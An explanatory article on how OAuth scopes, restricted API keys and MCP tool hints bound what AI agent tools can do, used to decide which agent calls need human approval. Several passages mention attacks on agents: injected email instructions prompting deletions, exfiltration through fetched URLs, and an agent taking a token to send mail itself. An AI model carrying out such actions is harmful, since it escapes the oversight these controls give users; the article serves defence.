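# OAuth scopes and restricted API keys: what they reveal about AI agent tools and what they limit

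## Why does a tool's code not show what its remote calls do?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions a developer has given it. One tool might search a mailbox, and another might refund a customer. Many tools do little more than send a request to another company's computers, where the main work happens. The request includes a credential, a secret string that ties it to an account. OAuth scopes and restricted API keys are two ways of limiting what such a credential allows. OAuth is the standard behind the web page that asks whether an application may read a person's calendar, and a scope is one of the named permissions on that page. A restricted API key is an account key that its owner has limited to chosen uses. Anyone deciding what an agent may do unsupervised can learn something from these permissions,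 which are worth checking because the tools' own code reveals less than it appears to.

Take a tool, written in Python, that sends an email which a user has already drafted in Gmail:

```python
def send_draft(draft_id, token):
    gmail = HTTPSConnection("gmail.googleapis.com")
    gmail.request(
        "POST",
        "/gmail/v1/users/me/drafts/send",
        body=json.dumps({"id": draft_id}),
        headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + token,
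                 "Content-Type": "application/json"},
    )
    return gmail.getresponse().status
```

The code specifies a Google server as the host and a path that identifies one method, a type of request the service offers. The request uses POST, the HTTP verb for submitting data (GET is for fetching it). The arguments are a draft's identifier and a token, which is the credential. A call is a method with concrete arguments, so each use of this function on a particular draft makes one call.

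The code that sends a Gmail draft does not name the recipients. According to Google's *Method: users.drafts.send*, the service sends the draft to the recipients listed in its To, Cc and Bcc headers, which are stored in the mailbox on Google's side. The same few lines of code can therefore send a lunch invitation to one colleague or a price list to every customer.

Code that deletes a record can leave out even more of what the call does. To delete a customer at Stripe, a payment company, a program sends one DELETE request with the customer's identifier in the path and no parameters. Stripe's *Delete a customer* warns that the deletion is permanent, removes the customer's card details and immediately cancels any active subscriptions. Someone who read only the request might reasonably think it just removed the customer's contact details.

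In that case the documentation supplies the information missing from the code, but it cannot always do so. Stripe creates an event whenever something changes in an account, and the account's owner can configure other systems to receive it. What those systems then do (email a receipt, close a ticket, ship a parcel) depends on how the business has set them up, which is not recorded in the tool's code or Stripe's documentation.

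Other effects depend on what the service has stored. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for harmful agent actions, lists ten office tools that change something. The arguments of a call to send an email show whether an outsider is involved. When the call cancels a calendar event, the event's participants must be looked up before the action can be assigned one of two severity levels.

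### Approval by consequence

People who run agents mostly don't want to check every call by hand. They want harmless calls to run automatically and dangerous ones to wait for approval. Someone therefore has to tell the two apart before the calls run, which is hard when a tool's code doesn't show what its remote calls do.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by programs called MCP servers. In July 2026, the project's blog reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

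The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It also lets a server attach hints to each tool to indicate, for example, that the tool only reads or that its changes are destructive. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers write that applications most commonly use these hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. An application may skip confirmation for a read-only tool from a trusted server, and show a dialog before a destructive tool runs. A tool without hints counts by default as potentially destructive and able to reach outside its environment. But the server's author writes the hints, and a server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway. The maintainers state that the hints do not enforce anything, and that applications must distrust them unless they trust the server.

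For most approval decisions, it is enough to rank effects in three consequence classes: reading, reversible change, and irreversible or outward-facing action. An undo button alone does not make a change reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the party on whose authority the agent acts can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A published message fails the last condition even if its author deletes it a minute later. The paper's own scale has five steps and suggests a policy for each.

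| Waghmare and Sufi's class | Suggested policy | Consequence class |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Act alone | Reading |
| R1, restorable | Act, then notify | Reversible change |
| R2, compensable at a known, bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Reversible change if nobody outside is affected, otherwise outward-facing |
| R3, hard to recover | Ask each time | Irreversible or outward-facing |
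| R4, irreversible | Never act alone | Irreversible or outward-facing |

Other papers classify actions differently. *CASEL* (2026), a control method for agents on long tasks, has four classes and provides for human approval of compensable and irreversible actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve, which range from reading a record through wiring money to creating further agents. The finer scales are useful to a bank, but they all require knowing what a call will do.

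The effects of a tool's remote calls are hard to establish, even for people who set out to catalogue them. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and labelled 62 per cent of them as having no effect and 21 per cent as irreversible. They drafted the labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches, and gave 148 ratings. Only 75 matched the catalogue, and 67 were higher. Because Sufi was checking his own project's list, the match rate doesn't measure accuracy. The ratings differed partly because of assumptions about whether outsiders would observe the change and who could carry out the recovery, and a tool's code is unlikely to settle either question.

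The choice of label also affects which calls need approval. Waghmare and Sufi could compare their labels with the servers' own hints for 481 tools. For 20 of these, calls would have gone through without approval under the hints but needed it under the catalogue, and for 41 the reverse was true.

Even calls in the bottom class can leak data. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but the request sends out an address that can contain stolen text. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. A rule that stopped only writes caught that action in 18 of the 29. A second rule also stopped possible outward channels once the agent had read data, unless the destination was on an approved list. It caught the action in all 29, and the 11 additional catches all depended on treating web retrieval as a possible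 leak. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule produced nine more approval requests than the first rule's 1,895. The runs all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody tested the second rule on a live agent.

### What a scan of 2,562 applications could count

Since source code is what auditors usually have, it is natural to scan it at scale. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, downloaded the code of 2,562 MCP applications from a public directory. Their program parsed each one and compared its function calls with a list of sensitive functions, sorted by the resource they touch:

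- File functions open, read or write files. They appeared in 613 servers (24 per cent).
- System functions start other programs or control running ones. They appeared in 1,237 (48 per cent).
- Network functions open connections or look up addresses. They appeared in 1,438 (56 per cent).
- Memory functions allocate memory directly or load compiled libraries. They appeared in 25 (1 per cent).

One server can fall under several categories. The categories suit the question Li and colleagues asked, which is how much power these programs have on the machine where they run. MCP servers often run on a user's own computer with little isolation, so a program that can start other programs there deserves attention.

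The network category gives almost no information about a tool's remote effects. Li and colleagues closely examined, among others, twitter-mcp, which publishes posts on X under the user's name, and web-research, which runs searches. In both, the network function they point to is `post()`. The difference in effect depends entirely on what the remote machine does with the request. So the 1,438 servers counted in this category may have remote effects that the scan could not detect.

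It may also be too low. A third server, blog-publisher, runs the version-control program git through a system function, and a program started this way can contact a remote machine even if the server's own source has no network function. The scan also skips third-party libraries, so it could miss requests that a vendor's library makes.

One finding from the scan does not hold up. Li and colleagues report that projects with ten GitHub stars or fewer (stars are roughly bookmarks) account for 1,837 "API calls", and infer that obscure projects use dangerous functions more aggressively. But the totals in that table add up to 2,562, the number of applications, so 1,837 is the number of obscure projects. A smaller share of these projects use system functions, 45 per cent compared with 91 per cent (43 of 47) of projects with between 1,001 and 10,000 stars.

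### How OAuth issues a limited credential

The tool's credential is another place to look, because the remote service should refuse any request that the credential's permissions do not cover. OAuth 2.0 is the usual way to issue such credentials to third-party software. The standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), begins with the practice it was meant to replace. A person who wanted a printing service to fetch her photos from a storage site had to give the printing service her password. It could then do anything on the site that she could, and she could stop it only by changing her password, which also cut off every other service that used it.

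OAuth separates four parties. Suppose Maria wants an agent application to handle her Gmail drafts. Maria is the user (the "resource owner" in the standard), and the application is the client. An authorisation server issues credentials, and a resource server holds the mail.

1. The application sends Maria's browser to the authorisation server. The request contains the application's identifier, an address to return to, and a scope string such as `gmail.compose`.
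2. The authorisation server logs Maria in and asks whether she consents to that access.
3. If she agrees, it sends her browser back to the application with an authorisation code. The code works once, and the standard recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. The application sends the code directly to the authorisation server and proves its own identity. The server checks that it issued the code to this application, and returns an access token.
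5. The application attaches the token to every request it makes to the resource server, which checks the token before serving the request.

The application never receives Maria's password. The Python function above receives the access token as `token`, which is usually an opaque string to the application. Nothing in the function shows what the token permits.

The scope lists the permissions as strings separated by spaces, each of which adds some range of access. A scope normally covers a set of methods, and a method may accept several scopes. Google's *Method: users.messages.send*, for example, lists four, any one of which is enough to send a message. The standard defines the syntax of these strings but leaves their meaning to each service, including whether a scope called `write` covers deleting or `calendar` covers inviting strangers. Hardt says only that the authorisation server should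 document its scope requirements. Two services can use the same word for quite different permissions, so an auditor has to learn each service's terms separately.

The scopes an application requests in its source code may differ from the scopes it receives. The authorisation server may ignore part or all of the request, but it must then tell the application which scopes it issued. If the application requests no scope, the server either applies a default or refuses the request. The set of scopes a credential actually holds is called its grant. An auditor can find the grant in the server's response or records, but the source code may show only the request.

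### Ordinary and restricted API keys

Many tools skip this exchange and use an API key, a secret string that the account's owner creates on the service's website and stores in the tool's settings. There is no consent page, and the key may have no limits. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that any person, agent or system with Stripe's ordinary secret key can do anything in the account, including creating charges, issuing refunds, reading customer data and triggering payouts.

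A restricted key works like an ordinary key but has a list of permissions. The owner sets each Stripe resource, such as customers or disputes, to None, Read or Write, with None as the default. If someone steals a key that can only read disputes, they can only use it to read disputes. When a request needs a permission that the key lacks, Stripe returns an error that names the permission to add. Stripe recommends restricted keys over ordinary ones, especially for AI agents.

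Replacing one Stripe key with another requires no new code, because Stripe's library and the requests stay the same. Two shops can therefore run identical code for a refund tool even if one shop's key also allows payouts and a payout request made with the other's would return an error.

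## What does a permission scope prove about a tool?

The reasoning about the two shops' Stripe keys applies to any credential whose permissions the service enforces. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) writes M(s) for the set of methods that the vendor lists scope s as authorising. The footprint A(F) of a grant F is the union of M(s) over every scope s in F, which is the set of methods that at least one granted scope authorises.

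The auditor then assigns each method in A(F) a consequence class. A scope usually authorises a method with any arguments, so the auditor classifies the method by the worst call the scope allows. Cancelling a calendar event counts as outward-facing, for example, because some events have outside guests. The most severe class in A(F) is the grant's ceiling. If the service refuses every request outside A(F), no request made with that token can directly have a worse effect than the ceiling.

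A permission scope that allows only minor effects rules out severe ones, but a scope that allows severe effects doesn't show whether the tool will ever cause them.

### A mailbox with five methods

Suppose a mail service has five methods and three scopes:

| Method | Consequence class | `mail.view` | `mail.manage` | `mail.send` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list` | Reading | Yes | Yes | No |
| `open` | Reading | Yes | Yes | No |
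| `label` | Reversible change | No | Yes | No |
| `erase` | Irreversible | No | Yes | No |
| `send` | Outward-facing | No | No | Yes |

A tool that summarises the inbox needs only the `mail.view` scope, which permits only reading. An auditor who knows that the tool has no other permissions can conclude, without reading its code, that it cannot delete mail. This remains true if the developer ships a careless update, or if instructions hidden in an email lead the agent to attempt a deletion.

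A tool that labels newsletters needs `mail.manage`, because no other scope authorises `label`. The same scope also authorises `erase`, which is irreversible. The scope proves only that the service would let the tool erase mail, not that the tool does so.

A tool that holds both `mail.view` and `mail.send` has a footprint of `list`, `open` and `send`, and the same ceiling as a tool with `mail.send` alone. But it can send the mailbox's contents to a stranger, which a tool with only `mail.send` can't do because it can't read the mailbox. The ceiling doesn't show that difference, so it is worth keeping the list of methods next to it.

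### Drafting without sending

Many people would let an agent draft their email replies but would rather press send themselves. A mail service can enforce this only if it offers a scope that allows drafting but not sending.

Gmail has no scope that lets an application create drafts but not send messages. Google lists three scopes that authorise creating a draft: `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` and a scope for full access to the mailbox. According to Google's descriptions, all three also allow sending. Maria's application asked for `gmail.compose` to handle her drafts, so it could also send messages in her name.

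Microsoft lets an application draft email without permission to send it. Programs reach Outlook mail through Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to the data in Microsoft 365. Microsoft states in its permissions reference that `Mail.ReadWrite` allows an application to create, read, update and delete mail, but not to send it. Sending requires `Mail.Send`.

| Permission | Save a draft | Send | Ceiling |
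|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | No | No | Reversible change (switching on notifications) |
| `gmail.send` | No | Yes | Outward-facing |
| `gmail.compose` | Yes | Yes | Outward-facing |
| `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | Outward-facing |
| `Mail.Read` | No | No | Reading |
| `Mail.ReadWrite` | Yes | No | Irreversible, unless deleted mail is recoverable |
| `Mail.Send` | No | Yes | Outward-facing |

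Microsoft's `Mail.ReadWrite` lets a drafting tool read and delete everything in the mailbox, while Google's description of `gmail.compose` mentions only drafts and sending. But a Gmail assistant that answers messages also has to read them, so it would need `gmail.modify`, or `gmail.readonly` alongside `gmail.compose`. Either way, it could read private mail and send it out. An Outlook assistant with only `Mail.ReadWrite` could also read private mail, but it could not use its token to email it to anyone.

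How suspicious a severe scope should look depends on whether the platform offers a narrower one that would do the job. Every Gmail tool that creates drafts must hold a scope that can send, so you can't infer the developer's intentions from it. Drafting in Outlook doesn't require `Mail.Send`, so if a drafting tool holds it, it is reasonable to ask the developer why.

The ceiling for `gmail.readonly` is higher than the name suggests. A 2024 copy of Google's machine-readable description of Gmail lists it among the scopes that authorise `watch`. Google describes this method in its method list as a POST request that sets up push notifications for a mailbox, and a separate method stops them. The change is small and reversible, but someone who relied on the scope's name would miss it. The Microsoft rows in the table are based on descriptions alone, so a full list of methods could raise the ceiling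 for `Mail.Read` too.

The vendors' warning levels are a poor substitute for consequence classes. Google classifies `gmail.send` as "sensitive" and `gmail.readonly` as "restricted", a stricter category that requires a security assessment if the application stores or transmits the data on servers. The categories reflect how much user data a scope exposes, so reading a mailbox ranks above sending from it. Microsoft marks the permissions that need an administrator's consent, and some of the results are odd. For example, an application acting for a signed-in user needs that consent to read an organisation's attack-simulation data, but not to both read and change it.

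### One name, one mailbox or all of them

`Mail.Read` is the name of two Microsoft permissions. The delegated permission lets an application read the signed-in user's mailbox. The application permission lets an application read every mailbox in the organisation without a signed-in user. `Mail.Send` has the same two versions, and the application version lets an application send mail as any user.

Microsoft's overview of Graph permissions illustrates the difference between delegated and application permissions with a user called Tom. An application acting for Tom with the delegated permission `Files.Read.All` can read only the files he can already open, whether he owns them, someone has shared them with him, or his role gives him access. With the application permission of the same name, it can read any file in the organisation.

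The name of a Microsoft permission does not reliably show what the permission allows. Names follow the pattern resource, operation, constraint, and a missing constraint is supposed to mean that the permission covers only the signed-in user's own data. `Mail.Read` has no constraint, yet the application version covers all mailboxes. The operation part is also inconsistent. `Mail.ReadWrite` does not allow sending mail, but the delegated permission `Notes.ReadWrite` lets an application share a person's notebooks as well as edit them.

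The data an application can access through a delegated permission also depends on the user. If a junior clerk and a head of finance approve the same application with identical permissions, it can open very different files for each of them. By default, users can often consent to delegated permissions for their own data, though some permissions require an administrator's consent and an organisation can tighten the rules. Only users with one of two senior administrator roles can consent to Graph application permissions.

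Some limits don't appear in the permission's name. Administrators can use a separate policy to restrict an app that has the application version of `Mail.Read` to chosen mailboxes. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) also describes resource-specific consent, which applies to a single team or chat in Microsoft Teams. Someone who owns two teams can use it to give an app access to only one of them.

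According to Microsoft's descriptions, both the delegated and application versions of `Mail.Read` allow only reading, but a token may give access to one mailbox or ten thousand. A useful record of a grant therefore includes each permission's name, its type, and any limit on the data it covers.

### Required, requested, granted and used

One tool can have four different lists of scopes, and only the granted scopes set its ceiling.

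| List | Where to find it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The vendor's page for each method | Which scopes would be enough for the job |
| Requested | The tool's code and settings | What the developer asked for |
| Granted | The authorisation server's response or records | The ceiling |
| Used | The service's logs | What the tool has needed so far |

Documentation for an API call often lists several scopes, any one of which is enough, like the three that authorise a Gmail draft. The list may also be incomplete. Microsoft acknowledges that its pages on Entra ID, its system for managing accounts, may deliberately omit some of the most powerful permissions to steer developers towards less powerful ones. This is sensible guidance for developers, but it can mislead an auditor who uses the page to find out which tokens could make the call.

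Installations of the same code can request different scopes. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for an MCP mail server, describes a calendar permission that the server requests only if the operator has switched on the calendar feature. Finding that permission in the source code doesn't show whether a particular company's server requested it. The requested scopes can also change during review. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* explains that Google may recommend narrower scopes when it verifies an application, and the developer must then agree to use them or explain why they won't work.

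Granted scopes are the hardest to see from outside. Longo and colleagues collected more than 8,000 applications for Microsoft 365 but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. When they tried three ways of installing the same Wikipedia application, only the Teams store showed any permission information. To see the permissions granted to applications in Microsoft's main marketplace, they had to set up a test organisation, install each application automatically, accept the consent prompts and read the permissions from the administrator's pages. This worked for 432 applications.

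The granted list can also grow after an audit. In Microsoft Entra, organisations can create accounts for AI agents from a template called a blueprint and choose whether those accounts inherit a fixed list of delegated scopes or all allowed ones. Under the second setting, the agents automatically receive any scope newly granted to the blueprint, so an auditor would have to check their scopes again.

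Microsoft blocks certain high-risk Graph permissions for every agent identity because, it explains, agents act autonomously. In Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), a tester tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 resources to such identities. Microsoft refused 97 and allowed 944, including six Graph application permissions that Compass classed as dangerous. Someone who knows that a tool runs under an agent identity can therefore rule out a few severe permissions, but still needs to check its grant for most others.

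Logs of used scopes help narrow a grant because they show which permissions the tool has never used. Microsoft recommends starting with a fixed list partly because it makes it easier to audit which permissions agents use. But past logs are weak evidence for approving future calls, since a tool that has never sent an email may still send one if its token allows it.

### Where vendors publish the link between scopes and methods

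Anyone can compute M(s) if the vendor publishes which scopes authorise which methods. Google does so through its API Discovery Service, which provides a machine-readable file for each API. In an example from Google's *Use the Discovery API*, the entry for a method that enables a service for a cloud project lists two scopes, `cloud-platform` and `service.management`. To find M(s), an auditor collects every method whose entry lists s. Xu downloaded the files for 517 Google APIs and found that 23,603 of their 23,852 methods had at least one scope.

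A scope in one of those lists may not suit every call. Google notes that the right scope can depend on the parameters a developer sends, and that the files document only which scopes are valid for a method.

Microsoft publishes a single file for Graph that links 919 named permissions to endpoints, the addresses that receive requests, and lists delegated and application permissions separately. Xu points out that the file does not record cases where a call needs two permissions together. If such cases exist, a simple lookup would wrongly show each permission as sufficient on its own. People can check a single permission by hand on the Microsoft Graph Permissions Explorer website, which shows the APIs that permission opens.

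Okta makes software for managing employees' accounts and logins. According to its *Scope-based tool loading*, Okta's MCP server reads the scopes in the access token at startup and removes any tool whose required scope is missing. If a tool later attempts an action without the necessary scope, the agent receives an error. Okta publishes a map of tools to scopes. For example, `okta_syslog` has a single scope for reading logs, while `okta_user_management` has one scope for reading user accounts and another for managing them. The map doesn't list the second tool's actions separately, so an auditor who sees `okta_user_management` in an agent's tool list still needs the token's scopes to learn whether the agent can alter accounts.

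For other vendors, the `security` field in an OpenAPI file, a standard machine-readable description of a web API, is usually little help, although it can include scope names. Xu generated 1,500 tasks from 1,263 OpenAPI files in a public collection and looked for tasks with more than one minimal sufficient grant, meaning that two or more grants would do the job and neither footprint contained the other. About 30 per cent of tasks in Microsoft's table were like this, but none of the tasks from the OpenAPI files were.

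Xu's explanation for that zero is that the field mostly describes how a program proves its identity, for instance with an API key or an OAuth token, and not what each credential would authorise. Two login methods listed there look equivalent even if one gives access to the whole account, so the zero may not mean that the other vendors have tidier permissions. Xu was testing for competing grants, so the result also doesn't measure how many OpenAPI files contain useful scopes. It does suggest that auditors should expect to consult the vendor's written documentation.

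### Labels that no service enforces

MCP's `readOnlyHint` resembles a read-only scope but is more precise in one respect, because it describes a single tool, whereas many tools may share one credential. However, the remote service never receives the hint. In the toy mailbox, a tool labelled read-only could still call `erase`, and the service would delete the message if the tool used a `mail.manage` token but refuse the request if it used a `mail.view` token.

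A scope tends to overstate what a tool does, because it often covers methods the tool never calls. A label can either overstate or understate what the tool does. Its developer would benefit from making a harmful tool look harmless, but has much less reason to label a harmless tool destructive. It is therefore reasonable to add an approval step when a tool is labeled destructive, even if the label's author is unknown.

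Both kinds of evidence can apply to one product. Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook* documents a connector through which agents use Outlook. It marks tools that create, update, send or delete data as writes and treats the rest as read-only. The connection requests `Mail.Read`, `Mail.ReadWrite` and `Mail.Send` together. If all the tools share the resulting token, Microsoft would accept a request to send mail from any of them, so Veryfront's own software would have to prevent the read-only tools from sending it.

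### When the ceiling holds

The ceiling is only as reliable as the four conditions behind it:

- The tool has no other credential. A second key in the tool's settings has its own footprint, which the auditor must add to A(F).
- The service enforces its scopes correctly. Documentation describes what the service should refuse, and an auditor can check part of it by sending a few forbidden requests from a test account.
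- The documentation is complete and up to date.
- The auditor has counted indirect effects. Stripe's events can set off actions in other systems, and some permissions allow an application to obtain further permissions.

Graph's `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All` is an example of the last problem. Microsoft warns that it allows an application to grant additional privileges to itself, other applications or any user. A footprint that listed only the permission's own methods would look like routine administration, even though the token could lead to almost anything in the organisation. The ceiling for such a permission has to include whatever the application could grant itself.

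Documentation can omit some of what a permission allows. Microsoft Graph Permissions Explorer's *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite* describes a permission to alter mail, including messages that are no longer drafts, but lists no published methods for it. A program that computed M(s) from that page would return an empty set and rate the permission harmless. Google's *Restricted Scopes* notes that the scope for full access to Gmail also covers IMAP, SMTP and POP3, older mail protocols that work outside Gmail's list of web methods. Microsoft titles the application permission `Notes.ReadWrite.All` "Read and write all OneNote notebooks", but the description beneath it mentions only reading.

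A scope's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. Microsoft's *Breaking Change Ahead* (2026) announces that from 31 December 2026, `Mail.ReadWrite` will no longer be enough to change the subject, body or recipients of a message that isn't a draft. An application will need one of the `Mail-Advanced` permissions, with an administrator's consent. This change narrows the permission, so an old audit would overstate what the application can do. Another change could widen a permission, so an auditor should record the date of the documentation along with the scopes.

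### Which calls to approve

The awkward case for anyone setting approval rules is a tool whose code looks mild and whose scope is severe. Treating the scope as a prediction would mean asking for approval every time a reading tool shares a token with a sending tool. Trusting the code would make the scope irrelevant in precisely the cases where it gives a warning. The following rule uses both:

1. Work out the ceiling from the granted scopes. If calls in that class may run unsupervised, let the tool run, whatever its code suggests.
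2. If the ceiling is too severe, look for a narrower credential that still covers the methods the tool needs. If there is one, switch to it and work out the ceiling again.
3. If there is none, go by the mild class only when a trusted person has reviewed the code that actually runs, the code fixes the host and the method, the agent can neither change the code nor read the token, and the vendor's documentation confirms that the method is mild.
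4. In all other cases, treat each call as if it belonged to the ceiling's class and ask for approval.

Step 4 will produce some unnecessary requests. These are usually less harmful than failing to ask, because a person can dismiss a request in seconds but can't recall a price list that has gone to every customer.

Step 2 fails for a Gmail tool that only saves drafts, because no Gmail scope allows drafting without sending. If the tool runs on a company server, with a fixed path for creating drafts and a token the agent never sees, step 3 allows it to save drafts without asking. The same code doesn't qualify on a laptop where the agent can run its own commands and open the settings file, because the agent could take the token and send mail directly. An Outlook version that holds `Mail.Send` should drop that permission at step 2. It would still hold `Mail.ReadWrite`, so the remaining concern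 would be deleted mail.

Under step 2, Veryfront's reading tools would use a separate connection that has only the `Mail.Read` scope. This reduces what the tools can do only if they cannot also access the token that allows sending mail.

Sometimes the mismatch is reversed, and the code contains a request to send mail although the token allows at most reading it. The request should fail. If the message arrives anyway, one of the four conditions is false, and the first thing to look for is a second credential.

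## How finely do published scopes separate reading from changing and deleting?

A developer can switch to a narrower credential only if the vendor has published a scope for it. Vendors publish narrow scopes inconsistently, sometimes within a single product. GitHub, for example, has a read-only scope for software packages but none for private source code.

### A code reader that can also write

A tool that looks for bugs in a company's private repositories, where GitHub stores each project's code, only needs to read them. But an OAuth application needs the `repo` scope to access private code. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, `repo` grants read and write access to code, collaborators and webhooks (automatic messages to other systems). It also lets the application manage an organisation's projects, invitations and team memberships. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* states that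 developers can't currently limit source code access to reading.

Companies that don't want to change code must therefore ask for permission to change it. Code Climate, a code-analysis company, promises in *Setting GitHub OAuth Permission Levels* never to write code to a customer's repository, but explains that GitHub supports no narrower scope for its purpose. Its service does make some changes, such as setting up a webhook and marking commits with a status, but none involves editing code.

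Elsewhere, GitHub's scopes are more finely divided:

| Resource | Read only | Also change | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | None | `repo` | `repo` for files, `delete_repo` for a whole repository |
| Packages | `read:packages` | `write:packages` | `delete:packages` |
| Repository webhooks | `read:repo_hook` | `write:repo_hook` | `admin:repo_hook` |

The `repo` scope would let the bug-finding tool go as far as adding an outsider as a collaborator on private code, if the user who approved the tool could do so. A tool that reads only public code needs no scope.

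GitHub's API responses list the token's scopes in one header and the scopes that the method accepts in another, so an auditor can check a token with a single request. As with Gmail's drafting scopes, an auditor can infer little about the developer's intentions from `repo`. But GitHub now recommends GitHub Apps, which use fine-grained permissions instead of scopes, so an auditor can reasonably ask whether the developer could switch.

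### What "write" includes

Microsoft's naming guide explains that `ReadWrite` in a Graph permission stands for reading, creating, updating and deleting. The descriptions of individual permissions don't always match. These four are from Microsoft's permissions reference:

| Permission | Create | Update | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AdministrativeUnit.ReadWrite.All` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `AccessReview.ReadWrite.All` | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
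| `AttackSimulation.ReadWrite.All` | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| `AuthenticationContext.ReadWrite.All` | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |

Someone who applied the guide literally might rate the last two permissions too severely. The first two allow deletion, which readers would miss if they took "write" to mean only editing.

The same permission name has also had different meanings in different Microsoft products. In Azure AD Graph, an older interface covered by Microsoft's *Permission scopes*, `Directory.ReadWrite.All` let an application create and update users and groups but not delete them. Microsoft Graph has a permission with the same name, so an auditor who finds a description through a web search should check which interface it belongs to.

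Microsoft has been adding permissions that separate these operations. `Group.Create` allows an application to create groups but not to change or delete them. Office 365 IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) reports two similar additions for user accounts, both alternatives to `User.ReadWrite.All`. An application that only creates accounts can now use `User.Create`, and one that only edits them can use `User.ReadUpdate.All`, which doesn't allow creating or deleting them. Because organisations can only use permissions they know about, the article recommends making someone responsible for watching for new ones.

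### Tasks with no smallest grant

People who advise giving a tool the smallest grant that works assume that such a grant exists. Xu tested this assumption on the tables where Google and Microsoft list the scopes for each method.

The toy mailbox shows how it can fail. Suppose the mail service withdraws `mail.view` and introduces `account.view`, which can read mail, contacts and calendars. A tool that summarises the inbox needs `list` and `open`, and two scopes now cover both:

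| Method | `mail.manage` | `account.view` |
|---|---|---|
| `list` | Yes | Yes |
| `open` | Yes | Yes |
| `label` | Yes | No |
| `erase` | Yes | No |
| `contacts` | No | Yes |
| `calendar` | No | Yes |

The `mail.manage` scope would let the tool erase mail, and `account.view` would let it read the user's contacts and calendar. Neither footprint contains the other, so each scope is a minimal sufficient grant, meaning that no other grant does the job with a strictly smaller footprint. Mathematicians call a set in which no member contains another an antichain. If the service restored `mail.view`, that scope's footprint would fit inside both of the others, and the tool would again have a single smallest grant.

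Xu's Google data covered 23,852 methods. Of the 23,603 that have at least one scope, 46.0 per cent accept more than one, and one method accepts 73. The Microsoft data consisted of 22,305 endpoint bindings, each linking an endpoint to the permissions that grant access to it. Xu separated the bindings into delegated access with a work account, delegated access with a personal account, and application access.

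Neither vendor publishes a list of the tasks people give to agents, so Xu generated tasks from the tables. A Google resource task consisted of every method for one resource, such as a calendar's events, if 2 to 25 of them had scopes. Other Google tasks were random sets of two, three or five methods from the same API. On Graph, a task was a group of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses began with the same two parts.

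For each task, a program then found every minimal sufficient grant:

1. It listed the scopes that authorise each method in the task.
2. It found every combination that included at least one scope from each list and would no longer cover the task if any scope were removed.
3. It worked out the footprint of each combination and discarded any whose footprint strictly contained another's.
4. If several combinations had the same footprint, it kept the one with the fewest scopes.

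If more than one grant was left, the task had no single smallest grant.

| Task family | Tasks | No single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, delegated, work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, delegated, personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, whole resources | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random methods | 25,020 | 3.4–4.0% |

The personal-account figure represents only eight tasks. The 147 work-account tasks without a smallest grant involve 51 distinct sets of competing grants (antichains), because one set often covers several related tasks.

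Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer scopes for each service, which may be correct. But a low rate doesn't show that a vendor separates reading from writing. A vendor with a single scope that allowed everything would have a rate of zero, because that scope would be the smallest one available for every task. Among GitHub's classic scopes, a tool that reads private code has to request `repo`, even though it also allows writing.

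A minimal grant can still let a tool edit data when it only needs to read. To list the summaries of a Google Analytics account, a tool can use `analytics.readonly`, which authorises 73 methods across three services, or `analytics.edit`, which authorises 148 across two. Both are minimal because each authorises at least one method that the other doesn't, so a program that checked only for minimality would accept either scope.

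The competing grants can also differ greatly in size. An application can edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel with a grant that reaches 6 endpoints or one that reaches 265. To manage projects in Firebase, Google's service for app developers, it can use a grant that reaches 248 methods or one that reaches 12,247. These are extreme cases. The median ratio of the widest grant to the narrowest in an antichain was 2.0 on Google's resource tasks, and 3.6 and 3.1 in Graph's two main modes.

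A vendor could remove any of these antichains by adding a scope that covers only what the competing grants have in common, as `mail.view` did in the toy mailbox. Xu puts 41 to 67 per cent of the competing pairs in a category where this would mean adding an intermediate permission to an existing area. In most of the other pairs, the two grants reach different sets of services, so the new scope would have to span parts of the catalogue that the vendor keeps separate.

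These percentages describe the two catalogues, and an agent that mostly reads calendars might never encounter the problem. The tables also omit limits on which data a permission covers. For example, Microsoft says `Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy` allows the same operations as `Application.ReadWrite.All`, but only on applications the calling application owns. A list of methods doesn't show this difference, which could be between controlling one application and controlling every application in a company.

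Xu is the paper's only author and used language models to help write the analysis scripts. The released files identify the exact versions of the vendors' tables, so others can rerun the counts.

### Is BigQuery's narrower scope the safer one?

BigQuery is Google's service for storing and analysing large tables of data. For the task of reading a BigQuery project's metadata, Xu found two minimal grants, each consisting of a single scope:

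| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods authorised | 286 | 565 |
| Google services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods counted as state-changing | 144 | 61 |

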